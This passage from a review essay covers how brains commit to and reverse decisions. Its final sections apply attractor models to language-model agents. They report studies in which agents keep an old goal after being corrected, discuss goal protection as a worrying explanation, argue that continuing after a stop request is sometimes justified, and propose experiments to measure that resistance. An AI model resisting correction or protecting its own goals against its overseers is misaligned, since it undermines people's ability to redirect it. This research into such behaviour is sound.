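The two 2025 studies also disagree about how many dimensions a decision needs. Genkin and colleagues argue that earlier methods find too many because they assume that each neuron's firing only rises or only falls with the underlying variable. If a neuron can fire most at some middle value, a one-dimensional decision can trace a curve through the population's activity. Luo and colleagues' method makes the assumption that Genkin's team criticises. They object that a rival method, which matches Genkin's, cannot yet separate the effect of incoming evidence from the network's own dynamics.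 The tasks also differ, since the still checkerboard in Genkin's study presents all its evidence at once, while the clicks in Luo's arrive over time. Applying both methods to the same recordings would help settle the disagreement, but Genkin's method would first have to handle changing input.

### Ramps or steps

Neuroscientists have also disagreed about whether individual neurons' firing rates change gradually or suddenly during a decision. In the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), part of the monkey's parietal cortex, average firing rates climb gradually while the animal watches moving dots. The usual interpretation is that the neurons accumulate evidence. In 2015, Latimer and colleagues argued that on individual trials, most of these neurons instead make a single jump to a higher or lower rate at an unpredictable time.

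An average over trials cannot show whether a neuron's firing rate jumped or ramped up on each one. Suppose the rate jumps from 20 to 40 spikes per second at a random moment in the first second of each trial. Averaged over many trials, it rises smoothly, just as it would if it had ramped up every time.

Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016) objected in *Comment on “Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps”* that the conclusion depended on unsupported assumptions about when accumulation takes place, and that the stepping model explained existing data less well. Latimer and colleagues replied in *Response to Comment on “single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex”* (2016) that these objections did not affect their main finding, which was that steps described the spikes of most of the neurons better than gradual diffusion to a bound.

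A single neuron's spikes contain little information about its firing rate at any moment. In 50 milliseconds, a neuron firing at 20 spikes per second produces one spike on average, and at 40 it produces two. If spikes occur at random, the slower rate still produces two or more in 26% of such windows. With 100 independent neurons that carry the same signal, the expected totals are 100 and 200, and they typically vary by only 10 to 14 spikes. Recording many similar neurons at once should therefore make the path of a single decision visible.

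Recording from many LIP neurons at once was difficult because neurons that respond to the same part of the visual field are not grouped together, as *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates* explains. Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024) did so with new probes in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*. On individual trials, the neurons' combined activity followed the wandering path that the drift-diffusion model predicts. The journal's editors judged the evidence "convincing", and Talluri and Nienborg (2024), in *Tracking the evolution of a single choice*, see it as further support for the model.

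The activity of a neural population can ramp gradually while individual neurons step, as in the simulations in *Cortical circuit-based lossless neural integrator for perceptual decision-making*. Luo and colleagues explain both ramping and stepping in their rats' neurons with a single abrupt change at commitment. Neurons equally involved in accumulation and commitment ramp up to the bound, while those involved mainly in commitment appear to step.

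Gradual ramps and sudden steps are both compatible with attractors. Wang's circuit can take a while to separate the options, so its activity changes gradually. A step can occur if the undecided state is itself an attractor and noise pushes the circuit out of it at an unpredictable time. *A Fluctuation-Driven Mechanism for Slow Decision Processes in Reverberant Networks* (2008) simulates a circuit in which such fluctuations drive the decision. Resolving the ramp-or-step dispute therefore would not show how hard a choice is to leave once the animal has made it.

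### What makes a choice hard to leave

In Wang's model circuit, a choice persisted after the dots disappeared only when self-excitation was strong, and most of that excitation came through NMDA receptors. The slow current through these receptors smooths out brief dips in firing that might otherwise erase the choice.

Dopamine could adjust the depth of an attractor from moment to moment. In the dual-state theory of Durstewitz and Seamans, which draws heavily on simulations of the prefrontal cortex, the effect of dopamine depends on which type of receptor dominates. When D1 receptors dominate, stronger NMDA currents and inhibition raise the barriers between states, whereas under D2 dominance the barriers are lower and the network switches more easily.

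Input from other regions may also contribute. *Emergence of cortical network motifs for short-term memory during learning* describes artificial networks that mimic 807 ALM neurons from six mice and include units that represent a region supplying input. The researchers disturbed these networks for half a second after the stimulus and counted how often the decision switched. The results supported their hypothesis that input from the parietal cortex affects how deep the basins are and how far apart.

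Measurements in real brains are less direct. *Neural Dynamics Underlying False Alarms in Extrastriate Cortex* summarises an experiment in which monkeys chose between rewards of different sizes and delays. How strongly prefrontal activity returned to its usual path was related to how consistently the animals chose. The strength of this return measures the steepness of the valley around that path, not the height of the barrier. Both increase with *a* in the simplest double well, but in a more complicated landscape a steep valley can have a low barrier.

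A circuit that relies only on a deep basin to resist distractions will also resist useful corrections. In Finkelstein's experiment, the second stimulation was a distraction only because the reward depended on the first. If the reward had depended on the latest stimulation, the second would have been a correction, and ignoring it would have been a mistake.

*Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* offers evidence that the brain can actively promote persistence. On a random 20% of trials, the researchers used light to silence the dorsal prefrontal cortex of six mice while the animals were choosing. The mice then showed less perseveration, the tendency to repeat earlier choices, but they also responded more slowly. This is only indirect evidence about basin depth, because repeating a choice on the next trial is different from holding on to a single decision. It does suggest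 that persistence can come with a benefit, in this case speed.

A choice can resist change without a deep attractor. Distractions reached the motor cortex of Finkelstein's mice at full strength but usually failed to change the choice if they came late. In Luo's rats, clicks after commitment had much less effect on the recorded activity. A weak signal fails whether a barrier protects the choice or evidence can no longer affect it. A stronger signal should cross the barrier, but it may have no effect in the second case.

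Brains can also keep a choice open when the task requires it. In *Stable choice coding in rat frontal orienting fields*, the evidence kept changing, so rats did better if they updated their provisional choices. Neurons in the frontal orienting fields, a region comparable to ALM, followed these changes rapidly. The paper contrasts this with the stable signals in Finkelstein's mice and suggests that both regions maintain choices that resist or follow new information, depending on the task. If so, an animal's resistance to correction depends partly on whether its training rewarded it for changing its choice.

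## How brains reverse a decision already made

Luo's rats seemed to ignore all clicks that came after they had committed to a choice, but people sometimes reverse a choice even after they have begun to act on it. In *Changes of mind in decision-making*, Resulaj, Kiani and colleagues (2009) studied this by having people report a decision by reaching for one of two targets, which left time to turn towards the other.

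### Swerving in mid-reach

Three people watched moving dots and, when ready, pushed a handle 20 centimetres to a target on the left or right. The dots vanished as soon as the hand left its starting position, so nobody saw new evidence during the reach. The hand usually went straight to a target, but sometimes it set off towards one and finished at the other. To check that they were not counting clumsy movements, the team ran 400 trials in which all the dots moved together, and only two met their criterion for a reversal.

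Reversals are uncommon. Löffler, Sylaidi and colleagues (2021), in *A Hierarchical Attractor Network Model of perceptual versus intentional decision updates*, put the rate in earlier studies of similar difficulty at 2 to 15% of trials and found a rate of 7.6% in their own experiment. *Movement Improves the Quality of Temporal Perception and Decision-Making* reports 3.4% in a task about the length of time intervals. In Löffler's experiment, 60.9% of reversals corrected an error. Most reversals in Resulaj's experiment did too, and all three participants were more accurate at the end of the reach than at the start.

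People may not use all the information they have when they first choose, because the brain takes time to process it and start a movement. Visual information takes about 200 milliseconds to reach the neurons that accumulate evidence, and a decision takes roughly another 80 milliseconds to start a movement. Resulaj and colleagues estimated the total delay in their task at 300 to 400 milliseconds. Evidence seen during that period before the movement arrives too late for the first choice, but the brain can still use it to revise the choice.

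The team could test this because the dots flickered randomly. Chance fluctuations in the first 150 milliseconds tended to favour the initial choice, while those in the last few hundred milliseconds had little effect on it. But on trials with a reversal, the late fluctuations tended to favour the final choice. This is evidence against two other explanations: that people had reconsidered old evidence, or that they had corrected a slip of the hand.

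In the team's drift-diffusion model, evidence keeps accumulating after the total reaches a bound. If the total reaches a new bound on the other side before a deadline, the person reverses. Otherwise the first choice stands. For one participant, the first choice took 13.2 units of net evidence and a reversal took 23.3, enough to move the total from 13.2 on one side to 10.1 on the other. Across the three participants, a reversal took 1.5 to 2 times as much evidence as the first choice. This is hysteresis, but it comes from the position of the new bound and requires no attractor.

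The table shows the model's predictions with that participant's values, omitting small biases to the left or right. At 12.8% coherence, for example, 27% of first choices are wrong. The model then has 324 milliseconds of evidence left to process. On average this evidence moves the total 12.4 units towards the correct answer, but the random spread is 18 units, so the total reaches the second bound after 41% of errors.

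| Coherence | First choice wrong | Errors then reversed | Corrections, as share of all trials | Correct choices reversed, as share of all trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2% | 44% | 24% | 10.6% | 8.7% |
| 6.4% | 38% | 29% | 11.1% | 7.5% |
| 12.8% | 27% | 41% | 11.0% | 5.1% |
| 25.6% | 12% | 67% | 7.8% | 1.6% |
| 51.2% | 2% | 96% | 1.6% | 0.1% |

Corrections are most common at intermediate difficulty, as they were in the experiment. Weak motion provides little evidence for correcting an error, and few errors occur when the motion is strong.

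A person who cared only about accuracy would use all the remaining evidence and then pick the more likely side. That strategy would produce more and later reversals than the team observed. The effort of turning the hand may explain why people demand more evidence before they reverse.

Other accumulator models have no separate bound for reversals. In *Embodied Choice*, the movement reverses if the accumulated total reaches the ordinary bound for the other option before the hand arrives. *A threshold-free model of numerosity comparisons* produces reversals from continuous fluctuations, with no threshold after the hand lifts off. Observing a reversal is therefore weak evidence for any particular mechanism.

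### Reversals that never reach the hand

In *Dynamics of Neural Population Responses in Prefrontal Cortex Indicate Changes of Mind*, Kiani, Cueva and colleagues (2014) looked for reversals in two monkeys that had not yet moved. The monkeys watched dots for 800 milliseconds, waited through an unpredictable delay and then looked at one of two targets. Electrodes recorded 100 to 250 neurons or small clusters of neurons at a time. A classifier predicted the choice from their activity in each 100-millisecond window. Just before the signal to respond, it was right in 86% of trials, compared with 56% for predictions from a typical single neuron or cluster.

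On a minority of trials, the predicted choice switched during the delay. The team used trials with short delays to check whether the early predictions were reliable. A monkey cannot know in advance how long a delay will last, so an early prediction in a long trial should be about as reliable as one in a trial that ended at that point. The classifier predicted the choice correctly in 76% of trials with the shortest delays and 87% of those with the longest.

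The switches resembled people's reversals. They were less common when the motion was strong, went from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong, and became less frequent as the delay went on. Peixoto and colleagues found similar patterns in the sign changes of their decision variable.

The classifier could have produced some of this pattern, since it made more mistakes early in the delay. If a monkey favours the correct target throughout, an early misprediction that later disappears looks like a corrected error. Kiani and colleagues counted every change of sign and acknowledge that neural noise may have caused some of them. They also say that their classifier does not explain how a monkey commits to a choice, so the switches are compatible with both attractor and accumulator models.

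Apparent reversals also occur when monkeys choose freely between targets, according to *Vacillation, indecision and hesitation in moment-by-moment decoding of monkey motor cortex*. How often researchers see them depends partly on which brain region they record from. *Neural population dynamics underlying evidence accumulation in multiple rat brain regions* reports that they are common in the anterior dorsal striatum but rare in the frontal orienting fields. A recording from one region can therefore suggest a firm choice while activity in another is still switching.

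### Acting before the network has settled

Albantakis and Deco explain reversals with an attractor model in which the movement begins before the network settles. Reversals would otherwise seem to count against attractor models, because a network that has settled into an attractor resists change. The model's circuit is a smaller version of Wang's, with 1,000 neurons. It registers a choice when one group of neurons fires at 44 spikes per second and leads the other by at least 10. Evidence keeps arriving for another 380 milliseconds, and a reversal occurs if the other group meets the same criterion in that time.

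Reversals in this circuit depend on strong input to both groups. As the shared input rises, the circuit approaches a point where a new attractor appears, in which both groups fire at fairly high rates. Near this point, the circuit takes longer to separate the options. The threshold of 44 spikes per second lies roughly on the boundary between this attractor and the choice, so the hand can start moving before the circuit has settled on an option.

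The new model reverses its choice before the circuit has settled, when reversal takes fluctuations about as large as those that caused the choice. A settled choice in Wang's circuit reversed only under a far stronger stimulus. The new model's reversals therefore do not show how deep the basin of a settled choice is.

The shared input has to be in the right range. The circuit matched the human data when each choice group received 155 extra input spikes per second. With 95, it produced far fewer reversals. With 195, it produced too many when the motion was weak, and in most of those trials the activity of the two groups never separated.

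Albantakis and Deco acknowledge that Resulaj's behavioural data cannot distinguish their model from an accumulator, and they propose comparing a display in which 20% of the dots move left and 10% move right with one in which 40% move left and 30% move right. The difference is 10 percentage points in both cases, so an accumulator that tracks only the difference should behave the same way in both. The attractor circuit receives more total input in the second case, so it should respond faster, make more errors and reverse its decisions more often.

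Random variation in the stimulus could complicate this test, because more noise has the same three effects on an accumulator. Neural recordings could then help tell the two models apart, because stronger shared input should make the attractor circuit's firing less variable from trial to trial, whereas noisier input should make an accumulator's total more variable.

### Fast deciders reverse more often

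In *A Multiple-Choice Task with Changes of Mind*, Albantakis, Branzi and colleagues (2012) gave 14 people the dots task with either two or four possible directions. People who responded faster on average reversed more often, with a correlation of −0.63 between response time and number of reversals. Resulaj and colleagues saw a similar effect within individuals. When they asked two participants to respond more slowly, both made fewer reversals.

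Changing one number in the attractor circuit, the firing rate that counts as a choice, reproduced the differences in how often people reversed their decisions. A threshold of 37 spikes per second fitted the average participant. A threshold of 22 matched the three people who reversed most often, and one of 52 matched the three who reversed least often.

Stronger self-excitation would also make the circuit respond faster, but it would make reversals rarer because a steeper landscape makes the first choice harder to leave. Speed alone therefore cannot show how strongly someone is committed. If a person decides quickly, frequent reversals probably indicate a low threshold, while rare reversals may indicate a deep basin.

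Four options led to more initial errors than two, but not significantly more reversals. The team compared this result with the predictions of a race model, in which evidence for each option accumulates independently. When the race model used the same threshold for first choices and reversals, it predicted about ten times too many reversals, and more with four options than with two. A separate threshold for reversals reduced the number, but the model still did not reproduce how reversals depend on the strength of the motion.

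This is evidence against independent accumulators, but it does not rule out Resulaj's model, in which evidence for one side always counts against the other. The attractor circuit has the advantage of linking speed to reversals through a single threshold, whereas two separate bounds can vary independently. However, the accumulator in *Embodied Choice* also uses the same bounds throughout, so lowering them would make its first choices faster and its reversals more frequent.

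### Returning to neutral

Late evidence may not explain every reversal. Atiya, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2020), in *Changes-of-mind in the absence of new post-decision evidence*, found reversals in a motion task that provided no additional evidence after the first decision. Most of these reversals followed slow initial responses. This is compatible with the finding that fast responders reverse more, because that finding compares people rather than trials.

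In the circuit model that Atiya and colleagues published in 2019, a group of neurons that tracks uncertainty can reverse a decision. When the two choice groups take a long time to separate, the uncertainty group becomes more active and excites both equally. If this extra input is strong enough, both choice attractors vanish and a single neutral attractor appears between them, so the circuit starts to move from its first choice towards the middle. As the uncertainty signal fades, the two choice attractors return, and the evidence and noise carry the circuit into one of them.

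In the landscape picture, the valley that holds the ball temporarily disappears, so the ball does not need a push over the barrier. An input that favours neither option can therefore undo a choice. When the team removed this input by cutting the connection from the uncertainty group back to the choice groups, the model still tracked uncertainty but no longer reversed its choices.

The simulation shows that this mechanism can work, but not that brains use it. An accumulator could imitate it with a rule that moves the total back towards zero when a decision takes too long. Recordings might distinguish the two if they showed both choice groups becoming more active and staying close together before a reversal. The model also predicts clearer reversals in neurons close to the motor output, which amplify small differences between the choice groups.

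### Changing the movement but keeping the goal

Resulaj's participants had only one decision to revise, but Löffler and colleagues added a goal that people chose for themselves. Their 17 participants silently picked one of two colours before each trial, then had to reach for the target that matched both that colour and the direction of the dots. If they changed their minds about the direction, they could make a longer diagonal movement to the other target of their colour or switch to a nearer target of the wrong colour.

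When people changed direction, they usually kept their colour. They changed only direction in 5.9% of difficult trials and changed both in 1.7%. The team estimated how strongly each person held to a colour from how much they slowed down when it conflicted with the dots. People who slowed down more were less likely to abandon their colour during a reversal (correlation of −0.50).

In a second experiment with 16 people, the team varied the distance to the target of the other colour. People changed both direction and colour in 2.6% of difficult trials when that target was close and 1.5% when it was far. The distance did not significantly affect how often they reversed their judgement of the dots. Distance therefore influenced whether people gave up their original goal, even though they learned nothing new from the task about which colour was better.

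To explain these results, the team built an attractor network with 12 groups of neurons. Two represent the intended colour, two the direction of the dots, four the effort of reaching each target and four the possible movements. The movement groups combine the signals from the other groups and compete with each other, and a strong intention reduces the noise in them. After the team fitted the network to the first experiment, the network correctly predicted the effect of distance in the second.

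The network outperformed several simpler versions of itself, including one without the cost groups. This supports including intentions and costs but does not show that the model needs attractors, because an accumulator can also include intentions and costs. *Motor Effort Alters Changes of Mind in Sensorimotor Decision Making* (Burk, Ingram and colleagues, 2014) studied the effect of physical effort using an accumulator with a change-of-mind bound. In such a model, effort can raise the bound.

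Cos, Pezzulo and Cisek (2021), in *Changes of Mind after Movement Onset*, mechanically disturbed people's arms during a reach and found that changes of mind also depended on the state of the motor system. How hard a choice is to reverse can therefore depend on what the person is already doing, as well as on how strongly they favour it.

### Too late to stop

People can change the direction of a reach partway through, but a button press is too quick for that, so a person who changes their mind must stop the press before it begins. Researchers study this with the stop-signal task, in which people respond to a signal as fast as they can but on some trials get a second signal to stop.

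In 1984, Gordon Logan and William Cowan described the task as a race between two independent processes. One leads to the response and the other cancels it, and whichever finishes first determines the outcome. If the stop signal comes d milliseconds after the first signal and the stop process takes s milliseconds, then

probability of failing to stop = probability that the response process takes less than d + s

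Suppose the response process takes 500 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 100, and the stop process always takes 200. If response times are normally distributed, a stop signal given 200 milliseconds after the response process starts fails in 16% of trials. A signal at 300 milliseconds fails in 50%, and one at 400 fails in 84%. Later signals fail more often even though neither process has changed, so this pattern alone is not evidence of a deepening basin.

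Researchers have to infer how long the stop process takes, because a successful stop produces no response to time. If people fail to stop half the time when the signal comes 300 milliseconds after the cue to respond, and their median response takes 500 milliseconds, the stop process must take 200. The race model also predicts that responses made despite a stop signal will be faster than average, because the stop process finishes in time to cancel the slower ones.

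In 2016, Schultze-Kraft and colleagues looked for the last moment at which people can cancel a movement they started themselves. *Free Will and Neuroscience* describes the experiment as a game against a computer. After a green light, participants waited about two seconds and then pressed a foot button whenever they liked. They earned points if they pressed before the light turned red. At first the red light came at random times. The team then trained a computer to detect the readiness potential, a slow change in brain activity before a voluntary movement, and to turn the light red when it predicted a press.

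People could still cancel the movement after the readiness potential had begun, but not if the red light came less than about 200 milliseconds before the movement. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* calls this limit the point of no return, but says it probably varies between trials and may be impossible to identify on a single trial. Matsuhashi and Hallett had earlier estimated the limit at about 130 milliseconds, according to *Probing for Intentions*.

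This limit may reflect the time it takes to stop rather than a state the brain cannot leave. People typically take around 200 milliseconds to act on a stop signal, so a signal that arrives any closer to the movement would fail even if the movement were still easy to cancel. The race model explains the result without an attractor, but an attractor model could also explain it if the activity that prepares the movement crosses a basin boundary shortly before the muscles respond.

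The limit also applies only to starting the movement. Resulaj's participants changed their minds too late to stop their hands from setting off in the wrong direction, but they could still finish at the other target.

### Confidence and contrary evidence

An accumulator that keeps running after the choice can also explain changes in confidence. In *A common mechanism underlies changes of mind about decisions and confidence*, van den Berg, Anandalingam and colleagues trace changes of mind and changes in confidence to a single process. *Metacognition in human decision-making* reviews other models in which accumulation continues after the choice.

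Confidence can also affect how people use later evidence. In 2020, Rollwage and colleagues asked people to judge the direction of moving dots and rate their confidence, then showed them more dots before a final decision. They recorded brain activity with magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields that neurons produce. When people were highly confident in their first choice, their brains processed supporting evidence more strongly and contrary evidence hardly at all. This made people less likely to change their minds when they were wrong.

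This selective processing can make a choice look more deeply committed than it is. In the double well with a = 1, if contrary evidence has only half its usual effect, a steady opposing input must be twice as strong to abolish the attractor, although the barrier is unchanged. A deeper valley could require the same increase, but such a valley would also make reversals caused by internal noise about 28 times rarer at D = 0.1. Weaker processing of contrary evidence leaves the rate of those reversals unchanged.

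Neither explanation requires an attractor. An accumulator could give less weight to contrary evidence when confidence is high, or require more evidence before a reversal. To distinguish reduced uptake of evidence from stronger commitment, researchers would need to measure both how new evidence affects neural activity and how often people reverse a choice when no new evidence arrives.

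## What the attractor account predicts for agents, and what else could explain persistence

Brains maintain a choice through neurons that keep each other firing. A language model agent has nothing that stays active between steps, so an attractor model of an agent needs a substitute for each part of that circuit.

### From a circuit to an agent

| Circuit | Agent |
|---|---|
| State | The context, plus the condition of the environment (files, forms, baskets) |
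| Evidence | Incoming text, such as user messages and tool results |
| Noise | Random sampling of tokens |
| Self-excitation | The agent rereading its own plan and past actions at every step |

The noise comes from how models generate text. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A single pick can settle the outcome. Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, sampled 20 completions of each of 61 prompts from a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. For 27 prompts, the model gave at least two correct and two false completions, and the correct and false completions usually diverged right after the first token. Wang's circuit likewise settled on a side by chance when the dots favoured neither.

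Armstrong's *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) comes closest to measuring self-excitation. He inserted "Yes" or "No" as a model's own answer to one question about a subject such as chess, then measured how the log-odds of a yes changed on a different question about the same subject. The inserted answer affected the next one in all 22 models he tested, but it could make the same answer either more or less likely. In one model, a different system prompt reversed the sign of the circuit that carries the effect. Rereading a plan therefore does not necessarily strengthen an agent's commitment to it.

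The comparison with a circuit fails in several ways. Anyone who can edit an agent's record can weaken or erase its commitment. A user's message stays in the record, unlike a pulse of moving dots, which ends, so a correction is closer to a steady input than to a brief push, at least until compaction removes it. Because the record keeps growing, an agent never returns to an earlier state, so an attractor has to be defined on something coarser, such as which plan the agent's actions follow.

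Nobody has found an energy function, the equivalent of the landscape's height, for an agent doing ordinary tasks. Song, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, estimated one for much simpler agents. If T(f→g) is the probability of moving from state f to state g, they define the difference in height by

ln [T(f→g) / T(g→f)] = V(f) − V(g)

with V measured in units of the noise. The heights are consistent only if the differences cancel around every closed loop of states. One test asked a model to turn a word into another whose letters, numbered from 1 to 26, add up to 100. Across 140 loops of three words, the differences cancelled to within the measurement error. In a second agent, which searched for mathematical formulas, the two sides of the equation had a correlation of 0.92.

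These agents kept only the latest word or formula, so they could return to an earlier state. But an agent that has sent an email cannot unsend it, so the reverse move has probability zero and the equation gives no finite height.

### Five predictions

If a plan is an attractor, an agent's response to correction should have a threshold in the dose (the strength, length or repetition of the corrective input). As with a steady push in the double well, a correction below the threshold should have little lasting effect, and one slightly above it should nearly always work. A response that grows in proportion to the dose would count against the attractor account.

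The dose of correction needed should also rise as the agent settles into its plan. If the landscape is fixed, the dose stops rising once the agent has settled. But if plan text keeps accumulating, it might continue to deepen the valley or move the agent further from the boundary.

Agents seem to find it harder to change course after pursuing a goal for longer. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had agents manage a simulated stock portfolio, first for profit and then to reduce emissions. The longer the profit phase lasted, the worse the agents did at switching. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, used newer models with the two goals reversed, and most of them did worse after 32 steps than after 16. Neither study varied the strength of the instruction to switch, so neither measured how strong it must be to make an agent change goals.

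Results on web tasks are mixed. When Zou and colleagues moved the user's message from 20% to 80% of the way through the task, Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate fell from 47% to 42%, but Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 47% to 57%. The agent has also done more useful work by the time a late message arrives, which could hide a growing resistance to correction.

The third prediction is hysteresis, meaning that a correction should work at a lower dose before the agent starts than after it has settled. Researchers can test this by raising the dose, lowering it again and comparing the two response curves. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) measures the area between such curves for an agent's simulated mood. The area was zero with no memory of past mood, 4.36 with simple persistence and 21.19 with the most inertia. But the curves also form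 a loop when a variable lags behind its input, even if it has only one stable state. Changing the dose more slowly shrinks a loop caused by lag but leaves one caused by two attractors largely intact.

When Akarlar copied an internal state from a false completion into a correct one, the output became false in up to 87.5% of trials. Copying a state from a correct completion into a false one corrected the output in at most 33.3%. This could mean that the false answer has the deeper basin, but a difference between two basins is not hysteresis. The controls measured only how often false runs became correct, so part of the gap may instead reflect the model's general tendency to get these prompts wrong.

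If a correction is too weak, the agent should relapse, meaning that it complies for a while and then returns to its earlier plan. This prediction needs an extra assumption, because in the simplest double well, a push that fails to carry the ball past the boundary never produces the other choice. Temporary compliance could occur if the correction directly controls the agent's next few actions while the rest of the record still favours the old plan. The agent would then return to that plan as the correction gets further back in the record.

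Finally, agents should end up with either the old plan or the new one, with few lasting mixtures, and those that start near the boundary should take longest to settle. Close to the hilltop, the ball's distance from it grows exponentially, so with a = 1, each tenfold reduction in the starting distance adds about 2.3 units of time. In an agent, the delay might appear as longer reasoning or several steps of wavering.

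Menon and colleagues found the split but did not test for the delay. Their agents pursued profit for 15 steps, then the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt to low emissions. Over the next ten steps, runs almost always followed one goal completely. The task made this more likely because the two goals required different stocks.

### Other reasons an agent might persist

Most rival explanations suggest a change to the experiment that would expose them.

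| Explanation | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent did not notice the message | Ask a copy of the agent what the current request is | It gives the old request |
| The environment still holds old values | Reset the environment but leave the record alone | The agent now follows the correction |
| The agent lacks the skill | Give a fresh agent the final request | The fresh agent fails too |
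| Another instruction ranks higher | Send the correction before any plan exists, then from a higher-ranking source | It fails at the start but works from the higher source |
| Persistence is justified | Make switching harmless and confirm who sent the message | The persistence disappears |
| The agent protects a goal | Compare equally disruptive corrections, only one of which threatens the goal | The agent resists that one, even without any plan text |

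Some models in Menon's experiment may have failed to switch goals because they did not notice the change. GPT and Gemini models reliably adopted the new goal, while Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to. The version of Sonnet that reasons before it acts usually switched. The researchers had edited the system prompt at the top of the record without adding a message announcing the change. They could not tell whether the failing models had overlooked the edit or had chosen to continue because of the earlier steps.

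Zou and colleagues describe a failure caused by old values left in the environment. A user wanted to compare walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University, then added that the trip should start from Randyland, a museum in Pittsburgh. One agent left the old starting point in the map's "From" field and reported times for the wrong route, while another changed the field and recalculated. In the attractor model, the form is part of the agent's state, but it keeps its contents without any feedback from a plan.

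The stock-trading agents also left old values in place. In the longer simulations, many of Menon's models named the new goal correctly and put new money into the right stocks but did not sell the old ones. Arike and colleagues saw the same imbalance even though their system prompt explicitly told agents to sell. Unclear wording can contribute. In a related test, GPT-5-mini followed its goal consistently only when the prompt stated that the budget included stocks the model already held.

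Menon and colleagues separately tested whether models rank the system prompt above user messages. The system prompt set profit as the goal, and a user message immediately asked for low emissions instead. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run, and Qwen3-235B did so the next most often. The Gemini models and the standard Sonnet usually followed the user. Rank cannot explain why Qwen kept its old goal when the researchers rewrote the system prompt, because the new goal then came from the higher-ranking source.

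An agent is sometimes right to continue after being told to stop. If it is moving a database, finishing the current table may be safer than leaving that table split between two locations. An agent that doubts the sender's identity may also have good reason to wait for confirmation before stopping.

Goal protection is the most worrying explanation, and behaviour in a single task is weak evidence for it. An agent that resists because of the plan written in its context should stop resisting when someone clears that plan. An agent that protects a goal acquired in training should resist in a fresh context too, and should resist corrections that threaten that goal much more than others that require just as much rework.

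### When context simply adds up

The alternative explanation hardest to distinguish from an attractor is simple addition of evidence. Each piece of text in the context counts as evidence for one course of action or another, and the model follows the one with the most evidence in total.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested a version of this idea. They showed Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of answers that fitted a persona, such as a narcissist, and measured the probability that its next answer would fit too. Without any intervention on the model's internals, their equation is

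log-odds of the persona = b + γN^(1−α)

Here N is the number of examples, b is the model's initial leaning (negative for an unlikely persona), γ is the weight of the evidence, and α makes each extra example count for less. The full model also covers direct changes to the network's internal activity, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities on held-out data.

The model switches persona when the log-odds reach zero, at N = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)). The switch involves no barrier, but it can still be abrupt because probability is an S-shaped function of log-odds.

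To apply this to an agent, suppose that each of n plan tokens adds e to the log-odds of the old plan, and each of m correction tokens subtracts d. Starting from even odds, the agent switches when n·e = m·d, or

m = n·e/d

The next table uses illustrative values, e = 0.01 and d = 0.2.

| Plan tokens (n) | Log-odds of the old plan | Chance of keeping it if uncorrected | Correction tokens needed to reach even odds |
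|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 4 | 98.2% | 20 |
| 800 | 8 | 99.97% | 40 |
| 1,600 | 16 | Over 99.9999% | 80 |

After 1,600 plan tokens, the agent has a 98% chance of keeping its old plan if the correction is 60 tokens long, but only a 2% chance if it is 100 tokens long. This looks like a threshold. The sum also reproduces the second and third predictions, because the correction needed to reverse the plan grows with time, and preventing the plan takes less correction than reversing it.

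It can also produce a split, because the agent writes more text in favour of whichever plan it follows, which pushes the total further from zero. In landscape terms, even odds are a hilltop, and the ground keeps falling on both sides without reaching a valley floor. After a weak correction, the agent can relapse briefly if it complies by chance for a step or two while the total still favours the old plan.

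The plain sum differs most clearly from the attractor account in that the amount of correction needed never stops growing. It levels off if older text loses weight. Suppose every token loses 0.1% of its weight with each token that follows. An agent that keeps writing plan text then approaches a log-odds of about 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, where new text only replaces the weight that old text loses. A correction of about 50 tokens would then reach even odds, however long the agent had been working. This level is an attractor, and it arises much as it does in Wang's circuit, where self-excitation balances the fading of activity. Accumulating evidence can therefore produce an attractor if the total settles.

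Bigelow's discount for extra examples does not by itself make the model settle. In the derivation, the discount multiplies the net evidence, so the two sides still balance at m = n·e/d, and the change around that point only becomes more gradual. The examples in the main tests all pointed the same way, so those tests did not show that opposing text subtracts from the evidence as the formula assumes.

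Repetition is a clear exception to simple addition. In *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) put up to 1,000 copies of the same assertion after a question. The effect levelled off, and some answers never changed. Their proof uses the fact that each attention head in a transformer, the network behind these models, gathers information from earlier text as a weighted average. Extra copies pull the average towards the assertion but cannot pull it past the assertion itself. Whether the answer changes depends on where this limit lies, and the team's estimates correctly predicted whether it would change in 80 to 86% of cases on average.

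An agent that ignores the tenth identical "stop" may therefore have reached such a limit, in which case its persistence doesn't show how deep its basin is. Token counts are also a poor measure of dose when the tokens repeat.

When Arike and colleagues replaced the whole profit phase with one token repeated to the same length, most of the persistence disappeared, so the length of the record was not the main cause. When they instead replaced the agent's own replies and tool calls with random strings, agents did worse as the number of such steps grew, apparently because they copied the pattern. Most of the correlations behind this result were not statistically significant. Both results are consistent with the agent treating its past actions as examples to follow, whether or not there is also an attractor.

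### An experiment that could separate them

Researchers can stop an agent mid-task, save its full state, including its record and environment, and run hundreds of continuations from exactly the same point, which they can't do with animals.

A suitable task would be to convert 60 data files to one of two formats that are equally easy to produce. Each file shows which plan the agent is following. The user asks for one format, then for the other after 0, 5, 15 or 30 files. The second message comes in four strengths, from a tentative preference ("the other format might be slightly nicer") to a plain instruction with a reason. A capable agent may always follow a plain instruction, in which case only weaker messages can reveal a threshold. An agent that carries on after a tentative message is not disobeying. Sending each message before the first file measures how persuasive it is when there is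 no plan to overcome.

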